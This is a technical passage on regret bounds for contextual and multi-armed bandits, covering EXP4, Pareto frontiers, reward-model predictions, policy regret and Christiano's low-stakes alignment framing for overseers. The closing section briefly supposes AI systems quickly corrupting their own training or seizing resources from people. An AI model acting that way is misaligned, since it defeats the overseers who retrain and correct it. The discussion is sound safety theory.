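| Learning rate | Regret to 100-bit policy | Regret to 10,000-bit policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0037 (best for 100 bits) | 37,200 | 1,880,000 |
| 0.0118 (in between) | 64,800 | 648,000 |
| 0.0372 (best for 10,000 bits) | 188,000 | 372,000 |

If the rate is tuned for a 100-bit policy, the bound gives no useful guarantee for policies longer than about 5,300 bits. Tuning the rate to each policy's length would raise that limit to about 72,000 bits.

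It helps to write the learning rate as C/√(KT), where C is a number the designer picks. The bound becomes

√(KT) × (ln(1/w)/C + C/2).

For a policy of b bits, ln(1/w) is 0.693b, so for any fixed C the regret grows in proportion to b times √(KT). A larger C makes the growth less steep but adds to the regret against every policy, including the shortest.

These bounds are on expected regret. Regret in a single run can be much larger because the estimates are noisy. *Explore no more* (Neu, 2015) analyses a variant called EXP4-IX, which limits this noise by adding a small constant to p before dividing. This makes the estimates slightly too low on average but prevents any of them from being enormous. With equal weights on all 100-bit policies and K = 10, its regret over a million rounds is at most about 77,000 with probability 99 per cent, roughly twice the bound on expected regret.

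### The open problem of 2020

Foster and colleagues asked in 2020 whether a learner under bandit feedback can get the square root of b for all lengths at once, as it can under full information, and offered $300 for the first solution. Their formulation uses nested classes of policies, Π₁ inside Π₂ inside Π₃ and so on. They wanted an algorithm whose regret against the best policy in Π_m is at most of order

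√(KT × (ln|Π_m| + ln m)), for every m simultaneously,

where |Π_m| is the number of policies in the class.

A weaker version would also have been acceptable. It allows the regret to grow as T^α × (ln|Π_m|)^(1−α) for some α between ½ and 1, apart from factors that depend on the number of actions and classes. The exponents must add up to one so that if the learner could learn a class when told to use it, the learner will still learn it without being told. EXP4 with a prior and a fixed C does not meet this standard. For example, if ln|Π| equals √T, which is 1,000 nats for a million rounds, a learner that knows the class has regret of order T^(3/4), so its average excess loss goes to zero as T grows. With a fixed C, the bound is of order √T × √T = T, which does not guarantee that the average excess loss goes to zero.

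Nobody had solved even the easiest version of the problem, which added the assumptions that the rounds are independent draws from one fixed distribution and that the true average losses follow one of the models from which the learner derives its policies.

### Why the earlier repairs fail

Methods that give each policy its own learning rate, as Squint in effect does, have a weakness that Foster and colleagues explained in 2019. In the regret bound for these methods, the noise term for a policy is the sum of that policy's own squared estimates, without the multiplication by p. If a policy keeps recommending an action that the learner takes once in a thousand rounds, its average squared estimate can be as high as 1,000 in each round, while the bound for EXP4 only has to allow for K = 10. A long policy can easily be in this position because it starts with a tiny weight. AdaNormalHedge has the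 same defect.

The learner could give every action a minimum probability by sometimes acting at random. This caps the noise, but random actions increase the learner's loss, and the best number of them again depends on the length of the policy. The simplest method of this kind explores at random at the start, then commits to whichever policy looks best. It should explore for about T^(2/3) × (K ln|Π|)^(1/3) rounds, which in the running example is 88,000 for the 100-bit policies and 411,000 for the 10,000-bit policies. A learner that explores for 411,000 rounds may lose far more than it should against the short policies, but after only 88,000 it has too little data to tell whether a long policy would do better. Foster and colleagues analysed an adaptive version that runs a statistical test after the first period and explores further only if the larger class looks promising. The exponents in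 its bound still add up to more than one.

The remaining option is the two-level scheme, which works well under full information because every copy of the basic algorithm receives every loss. With bandit feedback, a copy learns only from rounds in which the top level follows it, so a copy that is followed less often gets scarcer and noisier feedback just when it needs to recover. The Corral algorithm was designed to protect such copies. For M copies, its regret is of order M/η + ηTK ln|Π_m|, so the top level's learning rate η has to be tuned to the unknown class Π_m.

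### Marinov and Zimmert's frontier

The answer to the open problem is no. Marinov and Zimmert (2021), in *The Pareto Frontier of model selection for general Contextual Bandits*, showed that the best achievable regret against class Π_m is, up to factors that depend on K, the number of classes and logarithms,

max(C, ln|Π_m|/C) × √T,

where the designer may choose C but must use the same C for every class. In the next table, the first column of factors is for a class that contains a single favoured policy. The last row is for a learner that knows which class to use.

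| C | One favoured policy | All 100-bit policies | All 10,000-bit policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69 | 6,931 |
| 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 833 |
| 83 | 83 | 83 | 83 |
| Class known in advance | 0 | 8.3 | 83 |

Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000, so a factor of 6,931 gives a regret bound of almost seven million, which guarantees nothing. The designer can have factors of 1 and 6,931, 83 for both, or something in between, but not 1 and 83. The two regrets multiply to at least about T × ln|Π|, so reducing one forces a proportional increase in the other.

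For the upper bound, Marinov and Zimmert run one copy of EXP4 for each class under a top-level algorithm. Whenever the probability of following a copy hits a new low, the top level gives that copy a bonus just large enough to offset the extra noise in its feedback. The method also works when the top level combines quite different algorithms. For a plain list of policies, EXP4 with a prior and a single learning rate is enough. With a learning rate of C/√(KT), its regret is at most √(KT) × (ln(1/w)/C + C/2). This bound has the shape of the frontier, so it is about as good as the lower bound allows.

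### A safe action that reveals nothing

The lower bound for independent rounds comes from an example with three actions. Actions 1 and 2 are risky, because in each round one of them has loss 1 and the other has loss 0. Action 3 is safe, with a constant loss slightly below ½.

The context is a row of k fair coin flips. Policy i plays action 1 or action 2 depending on the i-th coin. Another policy always plays the safe action. The favoured class contains only the safe policy, and the large class contains all k + 1 policies.

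The learner may be in any of k + 1 worlds. In world 0, the coins are irrelevant and both risky actions lose ½ on average. In world i, the i-th coin is weakly informative, and the action policy i recommends loses ½ − Δ/2 on average. The safe action loses ½ − Δ/4 in every world. So in world 0 the safe policy is better than any other by Δ/4 per round, and in world i it is worse than policy i by the same amount.

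The loss of one risky action determines the loss of the other, so a learner that takes either one finds out everything about that round. Playing safe reveals nothing, because the safe loss and the coins look the same in every world. The learner therefore has to accept extra loss to get information, which turns out to be useless in world 0.

Suppose there are a million rounds, ln k is 6,931, and the learner guarantees regret of at most 1,000 against the safe policy, so C = 1. The proof then sets Δ to 0.0433.

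1. In world 0, each risky action costs Δ/4, or 0.0108. The learner can therefore afford 92,300 of them on average, and has at least an even chance of taking fewer than 184,700.
2. Fewer than 184,700 observations are too few to tell world 0 apart from all the others. For at least one world i, the probability of any outcome is at most ¼ higher than in world 0.
3. In that world, the learner therefore still has at least one chance in four of taking fewer than 184,700 risky actions. If so, it plays safe in more than 815,000 rounds and loses 0.0108 in each compared with policy i.
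4. Its expected regret against policy i is at least a quarter of 8,830, or about 2,200.

The figure of 2,200 is far below the upper bounds, so the theorem is a poor guide to the actual regret at this scale. It is more useful for showing how the loss grows. If ln k doubles while the allowance stays at 1,000, Δ doubles and the loss roughly doubles too. For a learner that knew the class, the loss would grow only by a factor of √2.

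Step 2 is the new part of the proof. Statisticians had long known that finding the good policy among k candidates takes about ln(k)/Δ² observations. Marinov and Zimmert proved that in this setting it takes about as many just to tell whether a good policy exists, which would be enough to decide whether exploring is worthwhile.

The example is artificial, but real systems have safe actions like this too. When Cursor's Tab model shows no suggestion, nobody learns whether the programmer would have accepted one.

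### Which learners the lower bound covers

Step 2 assumes that the learner decides which policy to follow before it sees the context. Marinov and Zimmert call such algorithms proper, and EXP4 is one. An improper algorithm could look at the coins first and save its risky actions for the rounds it expects to be most informative. The results for each case are as follows.

| How the rounds arise | Algorithms covered | What the theorem rules out |
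|---|---|---|
| An opponent reacts to the learner's actions | All | Anything below the frontier, apart from factors in ln K |
| Independent draws from a fixed distribution | Proper ones | Anything below the frontier, apart from constant factors |
| Independent draws from a fixed distribution | All | Any guarantee of the form T^α × (ln\|Π\|)^(1−α) |

The proof for the first row uses a different example. The game has several phases, each with its own best action that the learner must find by trial and error, and one safe action that is nearly as good throughout. The opponent starts a new phase as soon as the learner has tried the risky actions often enough to find the best one, so what the learner has found is out of date. The trade-off holds even if the learner is told about every change of phase. But the example needs an opponent who reacts to the learner's choices. If the times of the changes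 are fixed in advance, an algorithm that doesn't know the number of changes S can achieve regret of order √(SKT) plus a term of order T^(3/4). The frontier therefore does not always apply to policies that differ only in when they switch actions.

The third row settles the easiest version of the open problem, since the three-action example satisfies both of the extra assumptions. However, the result is about very long games. With the constants in the proof and C = 1, a game of a million rounds would require a class whose policies take about 2.5 million bits to describe, and no bound in this setting is informative for policies that long. Marinov and Zimmert also could not extend the whole frontier to improper algorithms. For the 10,000-bit policies in the running example, their theorems therefore do not rule out some improvement from a learner that studies the context before deciding whether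 to explore, provided that nobody is adapting to what it does.

### Classes with more structure

The lower bounds apply to arbitrary lists of policies, and some lists are easier. In 2019, Foster and colleagues considered losses that are a linear function of d features, where the learner does not know how many features matter. Finding the best linear rule takes a number of examples proportional to d, but estimating how much the extra features would help takes only about √d, so detecting a good policy is easier here than finding it. Their algorithm starts with few features, keeps testing whether more would help, and has regret of order T^(2/3) × d^(1/3). The exponents add up to one, as the open problem required. The result assumes that the features vary enough in every direction.

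They also ran a simulation with two actions and 1,000 features, of which only the first 10 mattered. The algorithm had lower regret than a standard method that used all 1,000. On average it also beat a version that was given the correct number of features, because it sometimes selected fewer than 10 and learned a nearly optimal rule faster. *Estimating Optimal Policy Value in General Linear Contextual Bandits* (2023) improves the tests for linear classes, especially when there are many actions.

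Other work since 2021 has mostly found more trade-offs. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) describes a frontier for linear bandits without the favourable assumptions. *Causal Bandits* (2024) finds that when learners try to exploit a causal structure that may be absent, the product of their regret with the structure and their regret without it must be at least of order T times the number of actions. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits* (2023) reports a 2022 lower bound showing that no method can choose perfectly among learners whose regret grows only logarithmically, even when rounds are independent.

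Marinov and Zimmert's lower bound also rules out some full-information algorithms. EXP4 runs a full-information algorithm on estimated losses, so one way to improve on it would be to use a better full-information algorithm. Foster and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that this algorithm would need a regret bound that depends on how much the policies' losses vary under the learner's own weights, multiplied by the KL divergence from the prior. Marinov and Zimmert showed that no such algorithm can exist, because it would violate their lower bound. The same argument rules out a slightly weaker algorithm that a separate open problem had asked for in 2016.

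*A second order regret bound for NormalHedge* (Freund, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the impossible bound by measuring the variation under different weights. *A Short Note on a Variant of the Squint Algorithm* (Luo, 2026) does something similar with a method that accepts any prior. Neither result helps the bandit learner. Freund and colleagues work out what happens when their algorithm is given estimated losses. The cancellation that kept the noise down to K no longer occurs, because the weights in the variance differ from the probabilities with which the learner acts.

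### Scoring the outputs nobody chose

The difficulty disappears if something can supply the missing losses. A reward model is trained to predict how a person would rate an output, and it can rate outputs that nobody saw. For example, it could estimate whether a programmer would have accepted a suggestion that the editor never showed. In the three-action example, the learner could then choose the safe action and still learn about the other two.

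The simplest approach is to run a full-information algorithm on the predicted losses. All the earlier bounds then apply to the predicted losses, and they no longer depend on the number of actions. If each prediction is within ε of the true loss, the learner's true total is at most εT above its predicted total, and the rival policy's true total is at most εT below its predicted total. The regret in true losses therefore exceeds the regret in predicted losses by at most 2εT. The next table uses K = 10 and, for the predicted losses, the two-level version of exponential weights.

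| Feedback over one million rounds | 100-bit policy | 10,000-bit policy |
|---|---|---|
| Observed losses only, best rate for each policy | 37,200 | 372,000 |
| Predictions within 0.01 | 27,400 | 80,800 |
| Predictions within 0.05 | 107,400 | 160,800 |

The figures in the last two rows hold for both policies at once, unlike those in the first row. Long policies gain the most from a reward model. For the short policy, a reward model with errors of 0.05 gives a worse bound than no reward model. The penalty for errors grows in proportion to T, while the bandit bound grows with √T, so an imperfect reward model eventually loses its advantage. With errors of 0.01, the 100-bit policy reaches that point after about 2.2 million decisions.

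This calculation needs more than the reward model's average error on typical outputs, because the learner shifts weight towards policies with low predicted losses, including any whose outputs the reward model rates too favourably. These errors go uncorrected if the learner never checks a true loss.

A more careful method starts from the predictions and corrects them with the observed losses. For the chosen action, the estimate is the prediction plus (observed loss − prediction)/p. For every other action, it is the prediction. These estimates are unbiased however bad the reward model is, and a good reward model makes them much less noisy, because only the prediction error is divided by p.

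*Taking a hint* (Wei, Luo and Agarwal, 2020) shows how much this can help. It measures a predictor by its total error E, the sum over all rounds of the largest squared error on any action. Without contexts, regret of order √E is possible, so accurate predictions lead to almost no regret. With contexts, the best possible rate is √E × T^(1/4), and the learner must know E to achieve it. In the worst case, predictions therefore help only if E is below about √T. For a million rounds, E must be below about 1,000, which corresponds to a typical error below about 0.03. If errors are 0.01, E is 100 and regret falls to about a third of its level without predictions. If errors are 0.1, there is no guaranteed improvement. These thresholds are rough because they leave out factors for the number of actions and policies, which are large when policies take 10,000 bits to describe.

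In practice nobody knows E in advance. Wei and colleagues show that when E is unknown, any algorithm that improves on √T with perfect predictions has regret that grows faster than √T in some situations where the predictions are slightly worse. The learner again has to choose which case to favour. They also give an algorithm that works without E and has regret of order √E × T^(1/3), but it beats √T only if E is below about T^(1/3), which is 100 in the running example.

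When an algorithm must find the best of M reward models, the added regret grows at least in proportion to M if there are contexts, but only with the logarithm of M if there are none. Once there are about √T candidates for T decisions (1,000 for a million), no algorithm can guarantee an improvement in the worst case, even if one of the candidates is perfect.

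## Bounds when policies must be tried one at a time

EXP4 can compare an enormous number of policies because many of them recommend the same action, so observing the loss from one action gives information about every policy that recommended it. It loses this advantage if no two policies produce the same output, or if a policy must run for a while before its effects show, as when a teaching method can be judged only by the final exam. In either case, trying one policy gives no information about the others. Each policy is then a separate arm, the bandit term for one of the options a learner chooses between.

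### How much one trial reveals

*Information Capacity Regret Bounds for Bandits with Mediator Feedback* (Eldowa, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) measures where a set of policies falls between these extremes with a number called its capacity. Each of the N policies assigns probabilities to the same K possible outputs, and the learner sees one output and its loss. The capacity is 0 if all the policies are identical and N − 1 if their outputs never coincide. It is never more than K − 1, so the problem stays manageable with ten possible responses, however many policies there are. The regret of EXP4 is at most 2√(e × capacity × T × ln N) or 2 ln N, whichever is larger.

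Suppose there are 1,000 policies and 1,000 outputs. Each policy puts a share ε of its probability on one output, different for each policy, and spreads the rest evenly over all the outputs. The capacity is then ε² × 999.

| Share ε on the policy's own output | Capacity | Regret bound, a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 274,000 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 27,400 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 2,740 |

The learner must see the output itself to benefit from the overlap. Eldowa and colleagues show that if it sees only the average loss of the policy it chose, its regret can be of order √(NT), or 31,600 here, even when the policies are almost identical.

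Policies that write long texts in noticeably different ways are close to the case in the top row, since two of them will almost never write the same thousand words. A reward model that scores features the texts share might still make one policy's results informative about another's, but the observed losses alone do not.

### Lattimore's frontier

Lattimore (2015), in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*, works out which guarantees are possible when the policies are separate arms. Each of K arms has an unknown average loss, and every observation is noisy. Let Rᵢ be the learner's worst-case regret against arm i. Up to constant factors, every learner has

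Rᵢ ≥ the sum of T/Rⱼ over all the other arms j,

unless Rᵢ is already of order T. Conversely, any list of regrets that satisfies this condition for every arm is achievable, again up to a constant. A learner that treats all arms alike gets √(T(K − 1)) for each, which is 31,600 for a million rounds and 1,000 arms.

Now suppose the designer wants a regret of only 1,000 against one favoured arm. The other 999 terms T/Rⱼ can add up to at most 1,000, so at least one of them is about 1 or less, and the regret against that arm is about 999,000. More generally, if we rank the arms from most to least favoured, the regret against the k-th arm is at least (k − 1)T/R₁.

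| Regret to the favoured arm | At least, to the 11th arm | To the 101st arm | To the 1,000th arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 999,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 99,900 |
| 31,600 | 31,600 | 31,600 | 31,600 |

The designer's choice of the smallest regret and the ranking determines the rest of the frontier up to a factor of about ln K.

Under full information, a learner can favour one of two policies without adding much to its regret against the other. It could have a regret of 0.4 against the first and 3,000 against the second. When it must try the policies one at a time, the product of the two regrets must be about T, so a regret of 0.4 against one leaves no guarantee against the other.

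The proof compares several possible worlds. In world 1, the favoured arm is best, with an average loss of ½, and every other arm k has an average loss of ½ + εₖ, where εₖ = 4Rₖ/T. World k is the same except that arm k has an average loss of ½ − εₖ, which makes it the best arm.

1. In world k, every round spent on a different arm costs at least εₖ. Since the regret is at most Rₖ, the learner spends at most a quarter of the rounds elsewhere and at least three quarters on arm k.
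2. In world 1, the same reasoning shows that the learner spends at least three quarters of the rounds on the favoured arm, and so at most a quarter on arm k.
3. The two worlds differ only in the losses of arm k. To behave so differently in them, the learner must try arm k often enough in world 1 to notice the difference, which takes at least 1/(4εₖ²) trials on average.
4. Each of these trials costs εₖ in world 1, so checking arm k adds at least 1/(4εₖ), or T/(16Rₖ), to the regret against the favoured arm. The costs of checking all the arms add up.

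For example, a regret of 31,600 against each of the 999 other arms makes εₖ about 0.126. The learner must then try each of these arms about 16 times, losing 0.126 per trial. The total loss is about 2,000, twice the allowance of 1,000.

The figure of 999,000 leaves out the constants. Lattimore states the lower bound with a constant of 8, which would make the figure for the worst arm at least 125,000. But the printed proof omits a square in step 3, and restoring it changes the constant to 16 and the figure to about 62,000. The lower bound therefore does not quite prove that the guarantee against the worst arm is empty at this scale, but the known upper bounds don't provide a guarantee at this scale either. For a version of exponential weights with a prior that favours one arm, the paper's formula gives 1,000 for that arm and 30 million for the rest.

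The algorithm that reaches the frontier is a small change to MOSS, a standard method that always picks the arm with the most optimistic estimate. It adds Rᵢ/T, the average regret per round that the designer is willing to accept against arm i, to that arm's estimated loss. In simulations with ten arms and 5,000 rounds, it beat ordinary MOSS when one of the two most favoured arms was best and did worse when any other arm was best.

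### The cost in bits

There are up to 2^b policies of b bits. If each is an arm and the learner treats them alike, its regret is of order √(2^b × T), so the bound now depends on description length through 2^b instead of b. For a million rounds, √(2^b × T) is 32,000 for 10-bit policies and more than a million for 20-bit policies.

No algorithm can avoid this, even without the noise. Suppose one policy of b bits has loss 0 in every round, all the others have loss 1, and nothing distinguishes the good one in advance. The learner can only try them in some order. With 10 bits, it finds the good policy after about 500 rounds on average, and with 20 bits, after about 500,000. With 30 bits, its chance of finding the policy within a million rounds is less than one in a thousand. For the 100-bit policy of the running example, which had a regret bound of 5,900 under full information, that chance is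 about one in 10^24.

A simplicity prior changes the order in which policies are tried, but it cannot shorten the search for every policy of a given length. Only a few policies can have a high weight, so a designer who moves one 100-bit policy to the front must leave nearly all the others where they were.

### A learner that competes with every program

Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts*, nevertheless built a learner for infinitely many policies. The policies are all the programs for a fixed universal computer, and a program of b bits has weight 2^(−b). Stopping each program after a time limit that grows each round keeps the learner computable.

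In round t, the learner explores with probability t^(−1/4). When it explores, it draws a policy from the prior, follows it, and divides the observed loss by the probability of this draw, as EXP4 does with actions. In other rounds it follows a perturbed leader, as in the two-level scheme for full information, and ignores the loss it receives. Over a million rounds it explores about 42,000 times.

On an infinite list, some policies have tiny weights, and dividing by the probability of the draw can make their estimated losses enormous. The learner therefore admits policies in stages. A policy of weight w enters in round w^(−8), and until then the learner assigns it the largest estimated loss that any active policy could have received.

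The regret bound against a policy of weight w is, up to a constant,

(1/w)^11 + ln(1/w) × T^(7/8) × √(ln T).

The eleventh power comes from the waiting time. The policy waits for w^(−8) rounds. By the end of the wait, the learner explores with probability w², and the smallest active weight is about w, so the charge per round can reach w^(−3). Over the whole wait, the total charge can therefore reach w^(−11).

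| Description length | Round of entry | (1/w)^11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 256 | 2,048 |
| 2 bits | 65,536 | 4.2 million |
| 3 bits | 16.8 million | 8.6 billion |
| 10 bits | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^33 |

After a million rounds, only programs of one or two bits have entered, of which there can be at most four. For a policy of 100 bits, (1/w)^11 is about 10^331. The theorem is of interest for its guarantee in the limit, where the learner's average loss is, with probability one, no higher than that of any program on the list.

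Poland and Hutter imagine a moderately complex task for which a good strategy takes only 500 bits to write down. Its weight would be 2^(−500), which is indistinguishable from zero in practice, so they expect such bounds to matter only for small classes with equal weights. An earlier version of the work, *Master Algorithms for Active Experts Problems based on Increasing Loss Values*, left open whether the algorithm might do better in practice than its bounds suggest. The later paper concludes that it mostly would not, because the algorithm keeps exploring policies long after it has identified them as bad.

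This bound is partly specific to the algorithm's design. A sharper analysis lowers the power of T from 7/8 to 3/4, and other settings bring it close to 2/3 but raise the power of 1/w. The paper leaves open which combination of powers is the best possible. Still, a learner that explores according to the prior needs about 1/w explorations before it tries a given policy even once, so regret exponential in bits is unavoidable for such a learner.

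The same thing can happen with only two actions. Thompson sampling draws a model of the world according to its current probability and takes the best action under that model. *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (Liu and Li, 2015) studies a case with two models in which one action has the same average reward under both. The other action is best under the true model, which has prior probability p, so the learner gets evidence only in the rare rounds when it draws the true model. The worst-case regret is of order √(T/p), or √(2^b × T) if p is 2^(−b). EXP4 shows the same dependence, up to logarithms, if its learning rate is tuned to benefit from a confident prior. With the rate C/√(KT) for a fixed C, its bound grows only in proportion to b. Regret exponential in the number of bits b is therefore avoidable when policies share actions, but not when they are separate arms.

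### Environments that react

So far, a policy's losses have not depended on the learner's earlier actions. Poland and Hutter designed their learner to handle reactive environments too, where actions affect later losses, and they give two examples of what can go wrong there.

The simpler example is heaven and hell. One policy always prays and the other always curses. The learner stays in heaven and loses nothing as long as it prays, but a single curse sends it to hell, where it loses 1 in every round forever. A learner that does not know the rules and tries both policies therefore ends up in hell. Its regret is still close to zero, because regret compares policies on the history that actually occurred, where the praying policy is in hell too and loses just as much. An overseer who assumes a low-stakes setting assumes that no mistake can be this harmful and permanent.

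The other example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player loses 0.3 if both cooperate and 0.7 if both defect, while a player who defects alone loses 0 and the one who cooperates alone loses 1. The opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the learner's previous move. Over a million rounds, a learner that always cooperates loses 300,000 and one that always defects loses about 700,000. But in any single round, defecting loses 0.3 less than cooperating, whatever the opponent does. Always cooperating therefore has a regret of 300,000 against always defecting, while always defecting has negative regret against always cooperating, so an algorithm that minimises regret round by round learns to defect.

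Longer trials solve this problem. Suppose the learner hands control to a policy for two rounds at a time.

| Learner's previous move | Loss from cooperating twice | Loss from defecting twice |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 | 0 + 0.7 = 0.7 |
| Defected | 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 | 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 |

Cooperation now has the lower loss in both rows. A more suspicious opponent might need ten peaceful rounds before it cooperated again, and then two rounds would be too short. Since the learner does not know how many rounds are enough, Poland and Hutter let the periods grow without limit. Decision number t lasts for t^(1/16) rounds, rounded down, which means one round until decision 65,536 and two rounds until decision 43 million. Policies also enter later, and the bound becomes (1/w)^22 + ln(1/w) × T^(9/10), up to a constant.

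With this method, the learner's average loss approaches the best possible if some computable strategy can bring the environment into an ideal course of events within a fixed number of steps, from wherever the learner has left it. Tit-for-tat meets this condition, but heaven and hell does not. A milder version, in which a learner in hell in round t can return to heaven by praying for t rounds in a row, also fails the condition. The learner explores so often that it almost surely ends up in hell for good.

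*On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) looks for the general condition behind such cases. Its main requirement, value-stability, roughly means that an agent can recover quickly from its mistakes. Some countable classes without this property are also learnable, so it is not strictly necessary. Uncountable classes, however, can be unlearnable. For example, if any infinite sequence of symbols may occur, then for every policy there is a sequence on which it predicts every symbol wrongly, so no policy can learn the whole class.

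How much a learner should explore also depends on who else is learning. Poland and Hutter simulated the game of chicken, in which each player wants to defect while the other gives in. Their learner came to dominate any opponent that yields after a fixed number of defections, however large. It gave in to AIXI, an idealised agent that plans ahead using a prior over all computable environments, because AIXI learned faster. But AIXI never learned to defect against the most stubborn of the simple opponents. Poland and Hutter doubt that a universally best amount of exploration exists.

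### Policy regret

In these examples the mathematics is sound, but it answers a question that nobody would ask. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, define policy regret, which is closer to the everyday meaning of the word:

policy regret = (learner's total loss) − (the loss the other policy would have had if it had been in charge from the start).

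The environment reacts to the learner in the first term and to the other policy in the second. If it reacts to neither, policy regret equals ordinary regret. In the heaven and hell example, a learner that curses in the first of a million rounds has almost no ordinary regret but a policy regret of about a million.

A learner can even reduce its ordinary regret by behaving badly. Suppose that after a certain action, every action has loss 1 in the next round. A learner that keeps repeating this action has close to the highest loss possible, but its regret stays constant because every alternative has the same loss in the rounds that follow. Arora and colleagues remark that such an algorithm only learns to make the alternatives look bad.

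Low policy regret does not imply low ordinary regret either. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) raises the question of whether it does. A player who always cooperates against tit-for-tat has no policy regret relative to either of the two constant policies, but the player's ordinary regret grows by 0.3 per round.

Policy regret is a more meaningful standard, but without further assumptions no learner can meet it. Any learner with ten actions must have at least a 10 per cent chance of opening with some particular action. Suppose the environment sets every later loss to 1 if the learner opened with that action and to 0 otherwise. The learner's expected loss over a million rounds is then at least about 100,000, whereas a policy that always plays any other action loses nothing. Ordinary regret is zero throughout, because all actions have the same loss in each round.

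The construction needs an environment that never forgets. Arora and colleagues show that learning becomes possible if losses depend only on the current action and the m actions before it. A fixed cost for switching from one action to another is an example with m = 1. The learner holds each action for a batch of τ rounds, where τ is larger than m, and then passes the average loss to an ordinary bandit algorithm as if the whole batch were a single round. After the first m rounds of a batch, the environment remembers only the current action, so the learner's losses are the same as if it had taken that action all along. If the ordinary algorithm has regret R(J) after J rounds, the policy regret against any constant action is at most

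τ × R(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ.

Long batches reduce the error from memory but leave fewer rounds for learning. The next table uses ten actions, a million rounds and EXP3, which is EXP4 with the actions as the policies.

| Memory m | Best batch length | Bound on policy regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (no batches) | 12,700 |
| 1 | 29 | 103,000 |
| 10 | 135 | 222,000 |
| 100 | 628 | 478,000 |

For a fixed memory, the bound grows as T^(2/3) instead of √T. In 2012 nobody knew whether this faster growth was necessary. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) reports that Dekel and colleagues showed it was in 2014, by proving a lower bound of order T^(2/3).

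### Opponents that respond to whole policies

The bounds in the last table are for ten constant actions. With a large class of policies, the bounds again include a penalty in bits. Nguyen-Tang and Arora consider a game that the learner plays many times against an opponent who responds only to the learner's current policy, and always responds to the same policy in the same way. Even so, the policy regret can be on the order of the number of policies or the number of games, whichever is smaller. The opponent may respond completely differently to two nearly identical policies, so the learner has to try every policy. Seeing the opponent's strategy after each game doesn't help, because it shows only the response to the policy just played.

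The number of policies grows quickly even in tiny games. With two actions, five states and four moves per game, there are 2^20 ways to assign an action to every state at every move, so trying each policy once would take more than a million games.

The problem becomes manageable if the opponent is consistent, meaning that its behaviour in a given state and move depends only on what the learner's policy does there. The learner can then combine what it observes under different policies. In the small game, it has to learn only 40 responses, one for each combination of state, move and action, instead of a million. The regret then grows with the square root of the number of games and depends on the number of policies only through its logarithm.

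*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends this to learners that see only part of the game's state. The result assumes that the opponent's response changes gradually as the learner's policy changes, and that the opponent either has a bounded memory or forgets at a steady rate. The algorithm keeps the same policy throughout each period, and the maximum period length doubles each time. It ends a period early if the data contradict the model that made the policy look good, and Arora shows that the guarantee depends on this test. The policy regret is of order √T up to logarithmic factors, with a constant that depends on the complexity of the set of possible worlds and opponents. A matching lower bound shows that √T is the best possible rate, even against an opponent that never reacts.

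## What the bounds would guarantee to an overseer of AI policies

An overseer who can't check every decision of an AI system would like to know that the system does about as well as some policy the overseer trusts. A regret bound is a guarantee of this kind. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed using such guarantees to reason about AI systems in the Arbital essay on online guarantees, and contrasted them with the more familiar batch guarantee. Under a batch guarantee, a system that has trained on enough examples does well on new examples from the same source. Christiano considers this almost impossible to use rigorously, because the data a system receives after training usually come from a different source. A regret bound covers any sequence of inputs, including one that changes halfway, but the system has to keep learning because the bound no longer applies once training stops.

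### Christiano's low-stakes goal

Christiano (2021) used this idea in *Low-stakes alignment* to isolate one part of the alignment problem. A setting is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, and only the system's average behavior matters, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. When the inputs change, the system may behave badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the damage adds up. The main remaining task is to find a good objective to train on.

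The condition is demanding, since it requires, for example, that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people. Even a low-stakes world isn't automatically safe. Christiano imagines one with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps, and points out that things could still go badly wrong if nobody understands the steps.

In the formal version, ρ is the most utility that one decision can lose, and k is the retraining delay, meaning that the system can learn from decision t before it makes decision t + k. The goal is for total utility to be within order ρk√T of what an aligned model would achieve.

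The loss from a decision includes its later consequences. It is the expected utility the decision gives up if an aligned system makes every decision after it. Suppose that aligned decisions throughout would give an expected utility of 100. The system's first decision lowers this to 98, its second is as good as the aligned one, and its third lowers it to 97. The losses are 2, 0 and 1, which add up to the total shortfall of 3. The losses add up to the total shortfall for any number of decisions, because each is measured from the value left by the previous decision.

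With losses defined in this way, a bound on ordinary regret also limits how much worse off the overseer is than if an aligned system had been in charge from the start. This removes the gap between ordinary regret and policy regret, but the losses can be too large for the bound to be useful. In the heaven and hell example, a single curse destroys all the value at stake, so ρ equals that total and the bound guarantees nothing. The losses are also impossible to measure exactly, since some consequences take years to appear. Christiano accepts this and aims only to do as well as the aligned model in expectation, given what one believes at the time.

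The argument also depends on having an algorithm that achieves low regret. Stochastic gradient descent, which trains neural networks by many small adjustments, has regret of order √T when the loss is convex, but the loss for neural networks is not convex. Christiano expects something similar to hold for them anyway. If gradient descent fails to find the best network, this limits unaligned models as well as aligned ones, so the relevant comparison is with the best model that training can find. A satisfactory alignment scheme must in any case come with an explanation of why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one. Christiano adds that the experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with the theory, but he names none.

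This is a reasonable argument for expecting good behaviour, but it changes the comparator. The overseer can now count on matching only the policies that gradient descent can find, rather than every policy of b bits, and those need not be the ones with short descriptions. Even in the convex case, the standard bound for gradient descent depends on the distance between the initial parameters and the comparator's, not on description length, so the initial parameters serve as a prior.

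### The goal in bits, with delay

Christiano's formula has no term for how complicated the aligned model is. Suppose the aligned model is a b-bit policy on a list with a simplicity prior, and the overseer can score every policy. Exponential weights with the right learning rate then has regret of at most ρ√(T ln(1/w)/2), or about 0.59 × ρ√(bT). No computer could keep a separate weight for every 100-bit policy, so the figures below describe an ideal case.

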